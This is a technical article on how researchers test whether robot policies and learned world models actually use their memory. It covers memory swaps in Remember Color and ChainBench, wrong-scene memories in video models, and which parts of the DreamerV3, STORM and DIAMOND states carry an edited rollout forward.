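- A numerical change moves every stored number by one *unit in the last place*, the gap between that number and the next one the computer can represent. For a number just above 1, this is about one part in eight million in the common 32-bit format, but one part in 128 in the coarser bfloat16 format.
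- A same-fact swap brings in a donor's records with, for example, the same cube colour.
- A different-fact swap brings in a donor's records with a different cube colour.

Each run ends in success or failure. Out of *n* pairs of runs, let *b* be the number in which the change turned a success into a failure, and *c* the number in which it turned a failure into a success. The net effect on success and the *outcome sensitivity* ρ are

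net effect = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, ρ = (*b* + *c*)/*n*.

Suppose a swap turns 10 successes into failures and 10 failures into successes in 100 pairs. The net effect on the success rate is zero, but ρ is 20% because 20 of the 100 outcomes changed. Anyone comparing only success rates would conclude that the swap did nothing.

The 20% doesn't show that the fact mattered, though. Fact specificity is the difference between the sensitivities to the two kinds of swap:

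θ = ρ(different fact) − ρ(same fact).

If different-fact swaps change 20 outcomes in 100, θ is only 2 percentage points when same-fact swaps change 18, but 17 points when they change 3. Both kinds of donor also differ from the recipient in camera view, arm position and movement. Subtracting the same-fact rate from the different-fact rate removes the effect of those differences as long as it is about equally large for both kinds.

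### Swapping a remembered colour

In Remember Color, a robot sees a coloured cube for five steps and an empty table for the next five. Several cubes then appear, and the robot must touch the one with the original colour. One version has three colours and the other has five. The policy follows the design of MemoryVLA, which keeps a bank of records of what the robot saw and did, and retrieves up to four of them for each decision.

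The robot attempts each episode twice, and its records from the first attempt stay in the bank for the second. The researchers replaced the contents of those records once, at the start of the second attempt. They left the retrieval keys unchanged so that the policy would at first select the same records as before.

| Condition | Changed outcomes out of 388 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 0 | 0% |
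| Numerical change | 46 | 11.9% |
| Same-fact swap | 51 | 13.1% |
| Different-fact swap | 55 | 14.2% |

Averaged over the two versions of the task, θ is 1.0 percentage point, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to 4.4.

When the researchers exchanged the remembered colour, 55 of 388 outcomes changed. Almost as many changed when they replaced the records without changing the colour (51) or changed only the last digit of each stored number (46), so the exchange showed no clear effect of the colour itself. No outcomes changed in an exact repeat, so comparing the exchange with that repeat alone would have seemed to give strong evidence of memory use, with the colour determining one outcome in seven.

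The direction of the changes also fits a general disturbance better than it fits the robot using the stored fact. A robot that used the donor's colour would touch the wrong cube, so different-fact swaps should only turn successes into failures. The reported rates imply that 33 successes became failures and 22 failures became successes. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

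Some episodes seem to have outcomes that are easily changed, whatever the alteration. Of the 46 episodes whose outcome changed after the numerical change, 21 (46%) also had a different outcome after the different-fact swap, compared with 34 of the other 342 (10%). For example, if the gripper is heading between two cubes, a tiny change in its path could determine which one it touches.

### What the null result leaves open

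These results do not prove that the policy ignores its memory, partly because the policy did little better than guessing. When it kept nothing between attempts, it succeeded 34.0% of the time with three colours and 23.5% with five, compared with 33.3% and 20% for a single guess. A policy that mostly guesses may make little use of the colour even when its memory holds it. By contrast, the replacements that did redirect robots in Put Back involved policies that almost always succeeded with their own history.

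Low success rates also make it harder to detect whether the robot used the donor's colour. If the robot would have failed without the swap, following the donor's colour to another wrong cube still counts as a failure. At the success rates above, this applies to about seven in ten pairs. Recording which cube the robot touched would have made those pairs informative.

The second attempt also shows the cue again because it starts from the same seed as the first. The robot therefore sees the correct colour before it has to choose and doesn't need the old record. A good policy would rely on the cube in front of it over a conflicting memory, so a different-fact swap should have no effect.

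It is also uncertain how much of the donor's information reached the decisions. The policy keeps writing to its bank during the second attempt and merges new observations into old records. The researchers later found that in 70 to 83% of attempts, every decision retrieved at least one replaced record that was still unmodified. The donor's information may have reached decisions more often than this, because a merged record keeps six of its eight replaced fields. However, the first two decisions of the second attempt always overwrote the records from the first two decisions of the first attempt. The robot sees the cue at the start of each attempt, so views of the recipient's own cue probably displaced the records most likely to show the donor's colour.

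The fourth difficulty is the installation routine. Both swaps and the numerical change use the same code to write records into the bank, but the exact repeat skips it. The 11.9% could therefore come from the altered digits, the routine, or both. A sham transplant would separate these effects, but the experiment doesn't include one.

Whatever its source, this background makes a small effect of the colour harder to detect. The researchers had assumed that same-fact swaps would change about 5% of outcomes, but they changed 13.1%. They had decided beforehand to treat the two kinds of swap as equivalent if the 90% interval for θ lay within 7.5 points of zero, which it did. But in their simulations with the actual background, the test accepted equivalence 70% of the time even when the true difference was 2.5 points. The upper end of the interval, 4.4 points, is about 31% of the sensitivity to different-fact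 swaps, so up to roughly a third of the changes from those swaps could depend on the colour.

The researchers also measured the test's sensitivity directly, by adding a small nudge to the robot's actions that depended on the fact. The test detected a nudge of 0.02 per step, which gave a θ of 7.2 points, but not one of 0.01, which gave 2.1 points. When the nudge of 0.02 did not depend on the fact, θ was 0.0, so θ does distinguish an effect of the fact from a general disturbance. But the nudge bypassed the memory, so this check can't show whether a fact in the bank would have reached the actions.

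A companion experiment avoided the delivery problem by altering the memory every time the policy read it. The task was Shell Game, in which the robot has to find the cup that hides a ball, and the researchers blacked out the cameras once the cups had closed. The numerical change altered 1.0% of 400 outcomes, compared with 6.75% for shuffling the numbers within each retrieved vector, 7.25% for replacing them with random numbers of the same mean and spread, and 6.25% for blocking the reads. The memory's contents therefore influenced behaviour well beyond the numerical background. But shuffling and random replacement both destroy the stored fact, so comparing them can't show whether the policy used the ball's location.

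### A reader that responds only to the fact

ChainBench, a benchmark from the same paper, makes the stored fact necessary. In one episode, the robot sees which drawer an object belongs in. Later episodes in the same scene add records of other objects. The robot then has one try to choose the correct drawer, and the closed drawers look the same whichever one is correct.

The researchers applied the four conditions to a scripted reader, a fixed program that compares the image features in a record with the average features for each possible answer and chooses the answer whose average is nearest. In 401 chains of episodes, the different-fact swap altered all 401 decisions, while the exact repeat, the numerical change and the same-fact swap altered none.

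This shows how clear the result can be when a system depends on one fact and the measurement records its decision. It is weaker evidence about learned memories, because the script responds to little except the fact, and the researchers supplied its records instead of letting an agent write and retrieve them. The paper has no similar positive control for a learned memory bank.

Scoring the decision instead of the robot's success was essential. In a separate test of the policy that carries out the decisions, repeating an identical instruction changed 26.7% of outcomes, and altering a single byte of the instruction changed 25.2%. With that much variation, scoring the swaps by success would have made it hard to detect anything but a large effect.

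With two drawers and 202 chains, memory raised the share of correct decisions from 53.0% to 100%, but the success rate rose only from 39.1% to 74.3%. Giving the robot the correct answer led to the same 74.3% success rate, so every remaining failure came from carrying out the decision.

### Video memories that help when they are wrong

Removing a memory can greatly hurt performance even if its specific contents hardly matter. Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, showed this by giving video models a valid memory from the wrong scene or object. They replaced only the value that the model reads at one moment and kept the query, the number of entries, their positions and all earlier computation the same.

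They measured how much of the memory's benefit remained. If *S*(*v*) is the model's score with the substituted value *v*, and *S*₀ is its score with no memory content, then

recovery = [*S*(*v*) − *S*₀] / [*S*(correct) − *S*₀].

The main experiment added a small trained memory to DINO-WM, a frozen world model that predicts future views as feature vectors instead of images. The error was the difference between the features predicted when the camera returned to a place and those from the earlier visit. On Ego-Exo4D, a collection of recordings of people doing skilled activities, the correct memory cut this error from 0.851 to 0.456. The table gives the recovery for other memory values over 933 return visits.

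| Value the model reads | Share of the benefit recovered |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 0% |
| Random vector | 1% |
| One fixed vector trained to reduce the error | 40% |
| Valid memory from another scene | 93% |
| Average of the training memories | 100% |
| Correct memory | 100% |

A memory from the wrong scene would give an error of about 0.48, close to the 0.456 from the correct memory. The average of the training memories provides the full benefit even though it contains nothing about the current recording.

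Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the memory repairs the model's current representation without adding information about the earlier visit. Two further controls support this. When they moved the average memory away from the values seen in training, recovery fell gradually from 102% to 1%. When they rotated the injected signal without changing its strength, recovery fell from 101% to 29%, then 2%, then zero. Recovery therefore requires a memory that resembles a normal one, but on these recordings it hardly matters which memory is used.

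The result was less clear on another dataset, TUM, where the average memory recovered 70% of the benefit. Only two recordings were available, and the 95% interval is 59–94%. A second world model, V-JEPA 2, gave similar results to DINO-WM. Its error was 0.1312 without memory, 0.0442 with the correct memory and 0.0455 with a wrong one.

WorldMem, a Minecraft video generator designed with a memory, depends more on context. A memory of a different place recovered 94.1% of the benefit in image quality when it came from the same recording, and 43.7% when it came from another recording in a different landscape. The model evidently uses information about the general surroundings, but information about the exact place adds little.

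SAM 2, which outlines a chosen object throughout a video, needs the correct memory contents. Its score for matching the object's region and boundary fell from 0.926 to 0.182 when Tiwari and colleagues gave it spatial memory of an object from another video. Replacing the memory with zeros gave 0.173. For objects that disappeared and came back, the score at their return fell from 0.459 to 0.000. The same method can therefore detect strong dependence on content, which makes the finding of weak dependence in DINO-WM more convincing.

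The SAM 2 result still doesn't show the model following the donor's memory. The donor's object is absent from the recipient's video, so the model loses its target. The controls also don't include a memory of the same object from another moment, which would be the closest equivalent of a same-fact swap.

*Beyond Success Rate* also found that a robot's predictions depended only partly on having the correct memory. After the researchers trained the memory components on demonstrations, the error in predicting held-out actions was 0.228 with an empty memory, 0.148 with a mismatched one and 0.123 with the correct one. The mismatched memory therefore gave about 76% of the correct memory's reduction in error. But when the robot acted for itself, it succeeded less often with the memory (10.2%) than with an empty one (18.4%). This might be because the training memories came from expert demonstrations,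 whereas the deployed ones recorded the robot's own behaviour.

### What noise and freezing can show

Another way to test a memory is to corrupt it. *μVLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that carries 64 memory vectors from each step to the next. The researchers replaced these vectors with random noise before every step, or set them to zero. The last column of the table gives the success of a similar policy trained without memory.

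| Task | Intact | Noise | Zeros | Trained without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember Color, five colours | 94% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Take It Back | 99% | 21% | 0% | 87% |

The drops in success show that the memory vectors influence behaviour but, as with RSM's cleared summary, they can overstate how much the task depends on memory. In Take It Back, the robot pushes a cube to a target and then returns it to where it started. A policy without memory succeeds 87% of the time, so memory adds about 12 points. Noise lowers success by 78 points, so most of that loss must come from the disruption itself. The zeros have a similar effect in Remember Color. A robot that had merely forgotten the colour would still touch the right cube about one time in five, but this one never did.

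The same fragility appears in a set of long tasks that need no memory because everything relevant is visible. A version of *μVLA* succeeded 95.8% of the time when it updated its memory at every step, but only 5.4% of the time when it carried out eight actions between updates. The memoryless policy it was built from scores 94.5% on the same tasks while carrying out eight actions at a time.

Freezing the memory is a milder intervention, because the policy still reads a value it produced itself. The researchers held the vectors at their value after the first step, when the cue was still visible. Success on Remember Color was 36%, well below the 94% with intact memory but above one in five, so the first value probably contains some information about the colour. The drop from 94% is hard to interpret, because freezing also stops the memory from tracking the robot's progress. On a task that requires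 intercepting a rolling ball, the frozen policy succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 39% for the policy trained without memory.

A transplant would be more informative than either method. The experimenter could exchange the 64 vectors between two episodes while the table is empty, then record which cube the robot touches. This policy is a much better candidate for a colour swap than the near-chance policy above, because it succeeds 94% of the time and the views during the pause are identical.

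### Checks for a null result

Before a failed swap counts against an interface, the experiment has to rule out other reasons for the failure:

1. The agent must need the stored fact. In ChainBench, decisions without memory were right 53.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two drawers, and knowing the answer added 47 points. Shell Game fails this check because touching the correct cup counts as success even after touching a wrong one. With the cameras on, the robot's first cup was correct in 88 of 177 successes with memory and 88 of 178 without.
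2. The agent must do the task well with its own memory, and the experimenter must record its choice. Otherwise the policy may have no use of the fact to disrupt, and poor execution can hide the choices it makes.
3. The replacement must reach the decision. In an early version of ChainBench, retrieval by visual similarity never selected the record with the answer in 211 chains, so replacing that record would have changed nothing. Tiwari and colleagues checked delivery in SAM 2 after replacing a second type of memory, the object pointer, left its score unchanged. The replacement had altered the model's internal values, and a very large random pointer ruined the outline, so the pathway was working.
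4. The experiment must be able to detect an effect that matters. This requires a positive control, a measured background from sham transplants and same-fact swaps, and a limit fixed in advance for what counts as negligible. An interval that includes zero is not enough.
5. The experimenter must replace every copy of the fact within the interface, unlike in the swaps that moved only one of Agent 3's three registers.

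Even a difference of exactly zero can fail these checks. In Shell Game with the cameras on, same-fact and different-fact swaps each changed 12 of 396 outcomes. The researchers withdrew this result as evidence about memory use because the robot could succeed after a wrong first choice and they had not checked delivery in advance. Their later audit confirmed delivery in only 61 to 68% of attempts.

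A null result that passes all five checks is strong evidence that the downstream module doesn't get the fact through the interface. Since the agent still does well at a task that requires the fact, the fact must reach its decisions by another route, so the experimenter should look for a side channel.

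## World models: which part of the latent carries the past

When a swap fails in a world model of the Dreamer family, the side channel could be another part of the model's state. Dreamer is a reinforcement learning agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on rollouts from that model. The model carries two kinds of state from step to step, so an experimenter transplanting "the latent" has to decide which kind to move, and when.

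### The two parts of the state

Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, set out the equations of DreamerV3, a widely used version. In this notation *h* is a recurrent state, not the history, and *z* is only one part of the interface. At each step the model first calculates *h* from the previous state and action *a*:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁).

It then draws *z* at random from one of two distributions, depending on whether it has an observation *x*:

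- encoder: *z*ₜ ~ *q*(*z* | *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)
- predictor: *z*ₜ ~ *p*(*z* | *h*ₜ)

Other parts of the network read both *h*ₜ and *z*ₜ to predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues.

The model uses the encoder when observations arrive from the environment. In *imagination* it uses the predictor to generate a rollout from a sequence of actions alone. Training penalises the KL divergence between the encoder's and predictor's distributions, but the penalty is constant below 1 nat, so the two can still differ somewhat after training. *DreamTest* (2026) adapts this kind of model to search for situations in which a trained agent fails.

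An observation enters the state only through *z*. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), which uses a similar model for a lunar landing task, points out that the encoder corrects *z* but does not change *h*. The recurrent state *h* changes one step later, when *f* takes the corrected *z* as input. So at step *t*, *h*ₜ can hold information from observations up to step *t* − 1, and only *z*ₜ can hold new information from *x*ₜ.

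### Transplants in imagination

Suppose the donor has reached the state (*h*ᴰ, *z*ᴰ) and the recipient (*h*ᴿ, *z*ᴿ). We run an imagined rollout from each state with the same sequence of actions, and we fix the random numbers that the predictor uses to draw *z*.

If we transplant both parts of the latent, the recipient's next recurrent state is *f*(*h*ᴰ, *z*ᴰ, *a*), the same as the donor's. The predictor then gives the same distribution in both runs, and the fixed random numbers give the same draw. The same argument applies at every later step, so the recipient must reproduce the donor's rollout exactly. Like any whole-state transplant, this test passes by construction if no variables are missing, so it can only reveal missing ones.

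If we transplant only *h*, the next recurrent state is *f*(*h*ᴰ, *z*ᴿ, *a*), so the recipient's past can affect the rollout only through its current *z*. If we transplant only *z*, the next recurrent state is *f*(*h*ᴿ, *z*ᴰ, *a*), and the donor's influence lasts only if *f* writes it into *h*.

It also matters when in a step we move *h*. If we move it before the predictor draws *z*, the draw comes from the donor's distribution and equals *z*ᴰ, so moving *h* alone is the same as moving both parts. Two experimenters could therefore get different results from the same model if one swaps *h* just before the draw and the other just after.

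In the T-maze, the part of the latent that carries the cue can change over time. On the first square, the model calculates *h* before it receives the cue, so only *z* can contain the cue. By the fifth square, *h* has to carry it, since the current observation no longer shows it. The encoder also reads *h*, so it may copy the cue back into *z*. Training doesn't discourage this copying, because the predictor can make the same copy and the two distributions still match. The table gives the cue that an imagined rollout should follow after each swap, assuming the model has learned to remember the cue and we swap after drawing *z*.

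| Moment of the swap | Move *h* only | Move *z* only | Move both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First square, cue visible | recipient's | donor's | donor's |
| Fifth square, *z* holds only the current view | donor's | recipient's | donor's |
| Fifth square, *z* also repeats the cue | depends on *f* | depends on *f* | donor's |

In the last row, moving one part gives *f* two conflicting cues, so a failure there could come from the unnatural combination.

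### Transplants with live observations

With live observations, the encoder can pull a transplanted state back towards the recipient's situation. If we transplant both parts of the state after the draw at step *t*, the next recurrent state, *h*ₜ₊₁, still depends only on the donor's state and the action. The recipient's next observation first affects *z*ₜ₊₁, and through it can change *h*ₜ₊₂.

How far the latent state returns to the recipient's own after a transplant should depend on what information the observations contain. Suppose the donor is two squares further along the T-maze than the recipient. After the transplant, the model should predict the junction two steps too early. When the corridor continues instead, the encoder can correct the model's estimate of its position. The cue never reappears, so the observations can't correct it, and the donor's cue should last until the junction.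 If the recipient's own cue returned, it must have reached the model by a side channel.

As in the two-bit task, the transplanted run should be compared with a restarted donor that receives the recipient's later observations and actions. If both runs use the same random numbers, they must again match exactly. The informative measurement is how quickly each fact returns to the value it would have had in the recipient without a transplant.

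An experimenter could also record the KL divergence between the encoder and the predictor after the swap. A large jump would mean the transplanted state conflicts with what the recipient observes, which would help identify pairs whose current situations don't match.

Apparently no published experiment has moved *h*, *z* or both between separate episodes of a Dreamer-type model, so these predictions are untested. The closest result with separate episodes comes from a recurrent policy without a world model. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), agents usually took about 250 steps to settle into a solution, but only about 50 when they started an episode with a hidden state saved after they had settled. Randomising everything in that state except the directions that ranked highest in a correlation analysis left the figure at 50, while randomising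 those directions returned it to about 250. Part of the state was therefore enough to shorten settling, but the speed of settling doesn't show whether that part held everything the policy needed from the past.

### Correcting an imagined rollout once

*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tests how long a change to a world model's internal state lasts. In the main intervention, the new value comes from the real observation of the same event, not from another episode. The experiment can therefore show whether a correction about the present persists, but not whether the state carries everything that distinguishes one past from another.

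The experiments used three models with different kinds of memory. DreamerV3 has *h* and *z*. STORM also draws a *z* at each step, but replaces *h* with a transformer's stored record of earlier steps. DIAMOND generates each image from the previous four and has no other memory.

Each model received real frames (64 for DreamerV3, eight for STORM and four for DIAMOND), then made four predictions without new observations. The researchers changed one internal value during the next prediction, then let the model predict eight more steps without observations. They compared this rollout with an unmodified one that used the same actions and random numbers.

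In DreamerV3 and STORM, the intervention replaced the logits of *z* with the encoder's values, which take the real image into account, and kept the recipient's *h* or transformer record. This is much like letting the encoder correct *z* once in the middle of an imagined rollout. In DIAMOND, the intervention replaced activations inside the image generator with those it produces when its previous four frames are real.

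The test covered 229 events from three environments, each with three sets of random numbers. For Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the score is the overlap between the predicted and real shapes. For Crafter, a simplified Minecraft, it is the weighted accuracy of the map tiles. For CoinRun, a platform game, it is terrain accuracy. The table gives the gain over the untouched rollout in percentage points.

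| Model | Environment | Gain at once | Average gain over the next eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 |
| STORM | Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 |

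All 18 gains have 95% intervals above zero. In six of the nine combinations, the average later gain was smaller than the immediate one, but in DIAMOND's Cartpole rollouts the gain grew to 12.71 points by the eighth step. An uncorrected error in the pole's movement probably grows with time, so an early correction would help more at later steps.

A correction can have a lasting benefit even as the prediction becomes less accurate. In one STORM rollout of CoinRun, the correction raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the correction and 61.3% without it.

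DreamerV3's gains are small partly because it made fewer errors to begin with. On the CoinRun levels used to prepare the experiment, its untouched predictions of the terrain were 94.2% accurate, compared with 90.7% for STORM and 82.1% for DIAMOND. The sizes of the gains therefore don't show which model carries corrections best.

One control comes closer to using a mismatched donor. On Crafter, the researchers gave DreamerV3 a value based on images from eight steps earlier in the same episode. The immediate effect went from a 2.71-point gain to a 0.48-point loss, and the average later gain fell from 1.24 to 0.42. The two replacements changed the internal values by almost the same amount, so the difference came from their content. Content mattered more here than in the DINO-WM audit, where a memory from the wrong scene preserved most of the benefit.

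The researchers also tested ten methods that learn to correct the state without the true value. Most had little effect, but one improved DreamerV3's Cartpole rollouts more than the true value did, with an average later gain of 3.22 points compared with 0.92. The edit that most improves a rollout can therefore differ from the value the encoder would supply, and it need not resemble the state's usual values.

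### Where the correction goes next

To find out which part of the state carried the correction forward, Yao and colleagues made the same change, then one step later restored one part of the state to its value in the untouched rollout and let the model continue. For DIAMOND, the two parts were the newest frame and the three frames before it.

The table gives the average gain over steps 9 to 24, in percentage points. If restoring a part removes the gain, that part was carrying the correction.

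| Model | Environment | Nothing restored | *z* or newest frame restored | *h*, transformer record or older frames restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 1.78 | −1.24 | 1.56 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
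| STORM | Crafter | 1.88 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
| STORM | Cartpole | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 0.61 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

In DreamerV3, the correction persists mainly through *h*, even though the original change was to *z*. The intervention changes *z*₀ and leaves *h*₀ alone, but the update *h*₁ = *f*(*h*₀, *z*₀, *a*₀) then carries the change into the recurrent state. Restoring *z*₁ replaces a single draw, while *h*₁ continues to influence every later step. Restoring *z*₀ instead would have undone the whole intervention, so the result identifies *h* as the carrier only from step 1 onwards.

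DIAMOND's correction persists through its newest frame. The corrected frame leaves the four-frame window after four more predictions, so any gain at steps 9 to 24 must have passed from one generated frame to the next. Restoring the newest frame almost completely stops this transfer. The comparison with the older frames is somewhat uneven because two of those three frames came before the intervention and were already the same in both rollouts. The window also can't keep information that is out of view for more than four frames, unless the model draws some trace of it into the images.

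In STORM, both *z* and the transformer record carry the correction. On Cartpole, restoring *z* removes 3.10 points of the 5.54-point gain, and restoring the transformer record removes 2.80. These reductions add up to slightly more than the whole gain.

Restoring one part combines values from two different rollouts, so some of the loss could come from the mismatch. Two DIAMOND rollouts became worse than the untouched rollouts when their newest frame no longer fitted the older frames. The researchers checked for this effect in three model and environment combinations by making a random change of the same size as the real correction and restoring the same part. For DreamerV3 on Cartpole, the loss from restoring *h* was 1.10 points after the real correction and 0.15 after a random change. For STORM on Cartpole, restoring either part after a random change caused no loss. The corresponding differences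 for STORM on Crafter were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the other six combinations have no such control.

The result for DreamerV3 was the same with a larger effect. One of the learned corrections improved its Cartpole rollouts by 4.95 points over steps 9 to 24. When the researchers restored *z*, the gain was still 4.77 points, but when they restored *h*, it fell to 0.28.

Restoring both *h* and *z* made the model reproduce every later frame of the untouched rollout exactly. This is the closest published equivalent of a whole-state transplant in DreamerV3. It confirms that *h* and *z* together contain the whole state in imagination, but the donor and recipient were two versions of the same episode.

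*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* examines the weights that store and use memories instead of the state they produce. A subnetwork with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept the agent's full performance on the task. These subnetworks appeared early in training, and applying them as masks improved partly trained agents. Edits based on them changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. The memory representations were also sparse, which could help an experimenter choose what to transplant. But a small set of weights can read and write a large state, so we can't infer from the 0.16% figure how much of *h* the agent needs.

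### Redirecting a rollout with four numbers

Changing one part of the state can redirect a model even when that part is far from a sufficient Markov state. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, August 2026) gives an example with two round objects that move around a square arena and bounce off each other and the walls.

Their model has a state of 192 numbers, of which 160 are recurrent and play the role of *h*. The other 32 play the role of *z* because the model corrects them when it has an observation and predicts them when it doesn't. Unlike *z*, they involve no random draws. The model observes the objects' positions and velocities in frames 0 to 4, receives nothing in frames 5 and 6, and observes them again in frame 7.

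For each test, the researchers made two versions of an episode with the same history up to frame 7. In the second, they changed one component of one object's velocity at that frame by up to 0.264. They ran the model on both and recorded the difference between its internal states.

From 1,024 such differences, they found the few directions in the 192-dimensional state that accounted for most of the variation. They then trained a linear map to choose how far to move along each direction, given the requested change in velocity and the objects' actual positions and velocities. With *U* for the chosen directions and *c* for the distances, the new state is

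*s** = *s* + *Uc*.

They made this change once and let the model run for 12 steps without observations. The test counted as a success only if the edited object followed its new path and unaffected quantities stayed the same.

Four directions were the fewest that worked among the numbers tried. The method was tested on three newly trained models, separately for rollouts without a collision and rollouts in which the edit affected what happened around one. Two models passed both tests. The third succeeded in 97% of the collision rollouts but only 71% of those without a collision, which was too few to pass. Random changes of the same size failed in all three models, so the direction of the change mattered.

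The directions chosen at frame 7 also worked at frames 5, 6, 8 and 9. Directions chosen from changes to one velocity component redirected an object in about 90% of cases when both of its components changed. The method is therefore usable for controlling the model within this range.

Adding the full difference between the two internal states, instead of only its four-dimensional part, reproduced the altered rollout in all 1,536 cases, as any whole-state transplant must.

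Position edits failed. The researchers moved an object by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 and tried to reproduce the change in the model's state. The rollouts met the basic accuracy requirement, but so did rollouts with a random change or no change at all. The edits also failed the stricter test of outperforming an edit aimed at the wrong object. The shifts may have been too small for the basic requirement to detect. A velocity change of 0.264 moves an object about 0.79 over the 12 steps if it doesn't hit anything, whereas the largest position edit moves it only 0.20. The result shows why edited rollouts need controls, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks position information.

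### Why redirection doesn't imply a closed state

A single moving object shows the difference between redirecting a system and summarising it. Suppose the object starts at horizontal position 1 and moves right at a speed of 0.3. After 12 steps of 0.25 time units each, it reaches 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9. If we change only its speed, by adding 0.264, we redirect it to about 2.69.

The velocity still isn't a sufficient state, because we can't predict where the object will be without knowing where it started. It also fails the update condition, because whether it changes sign depends on the position. An object that starts at position 4 with the new velocity hits the wall at 4.75 and turns back, while the object at position 1 keeps going. A summary that meets the update condition is *closed*.

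The four directions in the collision model have the same limitation. The future of the two objects depends on eight numbers, two for each object's position and two for its velocity. The edit changes the velocities and leaves everything else in the recipient's state as it was, including the positions. If we copied only the values along those four directions from an unrelated episode, the recipient would probably still predict objects near the positions from its own episode.

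Liu and Chen also measured how the edit spreads. They approximated the model's one-step update with a matrix and calculated how much of a change along the four directions stayed within them after one step. Only 1.6 to 2.8% did, and the rest went into the other 188 dimensions. Recording only the original four values at that point would therefore miss most of the change.

The edit doesn't spread at random, however. In a follow-up, Chen and Liu (September 2026), in *Compact but Moving*, tracked it through the rollout. Write *δ*ₖ for the difference between the edited and untouched states after *k* steps. If the difference is small, the next one is approximately

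*δ*ₖ₊₁ ≈ *J*ₖ*δ*ₖ,

where *J*ₖ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's update, calculated at the untouched state. Multiplying the original four directions by *J*₀, then *J*₁ and so on gives a new set of up to four directions at every step.

In three models, the original directions contained 0.8 to 13.7% of the edit's squared size after one step, while the moving directions contained 86.9 to 97.4%. After 12 steps, the original directions contained 1.4 to 10.6% and the moving directions contained 87.8 to 98.3%.

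The moving part of the edit was also enough to control later predictions. At each of the first ten steps, the researchers took the untouched state, added the difference predicted by the matrices, and let the model continue from there. Across nine models, this typically recovered 74 to 103% of the original edit's improvement. Above 100%, the restarted rollout came closer to the model's own rollout for the changed velocity than the originally edited rollout did.

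An LSTM with a state of 384 numbers gave similar results when edited in six directions. The moving directions contained 93.6 to 99.7% of the difference, and restarts recovered 89.4 to 98.6% of the improvement. This was an easier test of control because the researchers calculated the initial edit from the altered state itself instead of predicting it from the requested change.

Four moving directions do not provide a small state either, because calculating how they move requires *J*ₖ, which depends on all 192 numbers in the untouched state at every step. The four distances describe how the edited rollout differs from the untouched one, so they are useless without it. Chen and Liu therefore conclude that their experiments neither establish nor rule out a smaller closed state.

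An experimenter could look for one by copying a proposed set of coordinates from a single donor into many recipients, as in the two-bit task. Given the same later inputs, the recipients should agree on both the copied coordinates and their predictions at every later step. In a Dreamer-type model, *h* passes both tests by construction if it is swapped just before *z* is drawn, so the experiment is informative only when the proposed coordinates are a proper subset of *h*.
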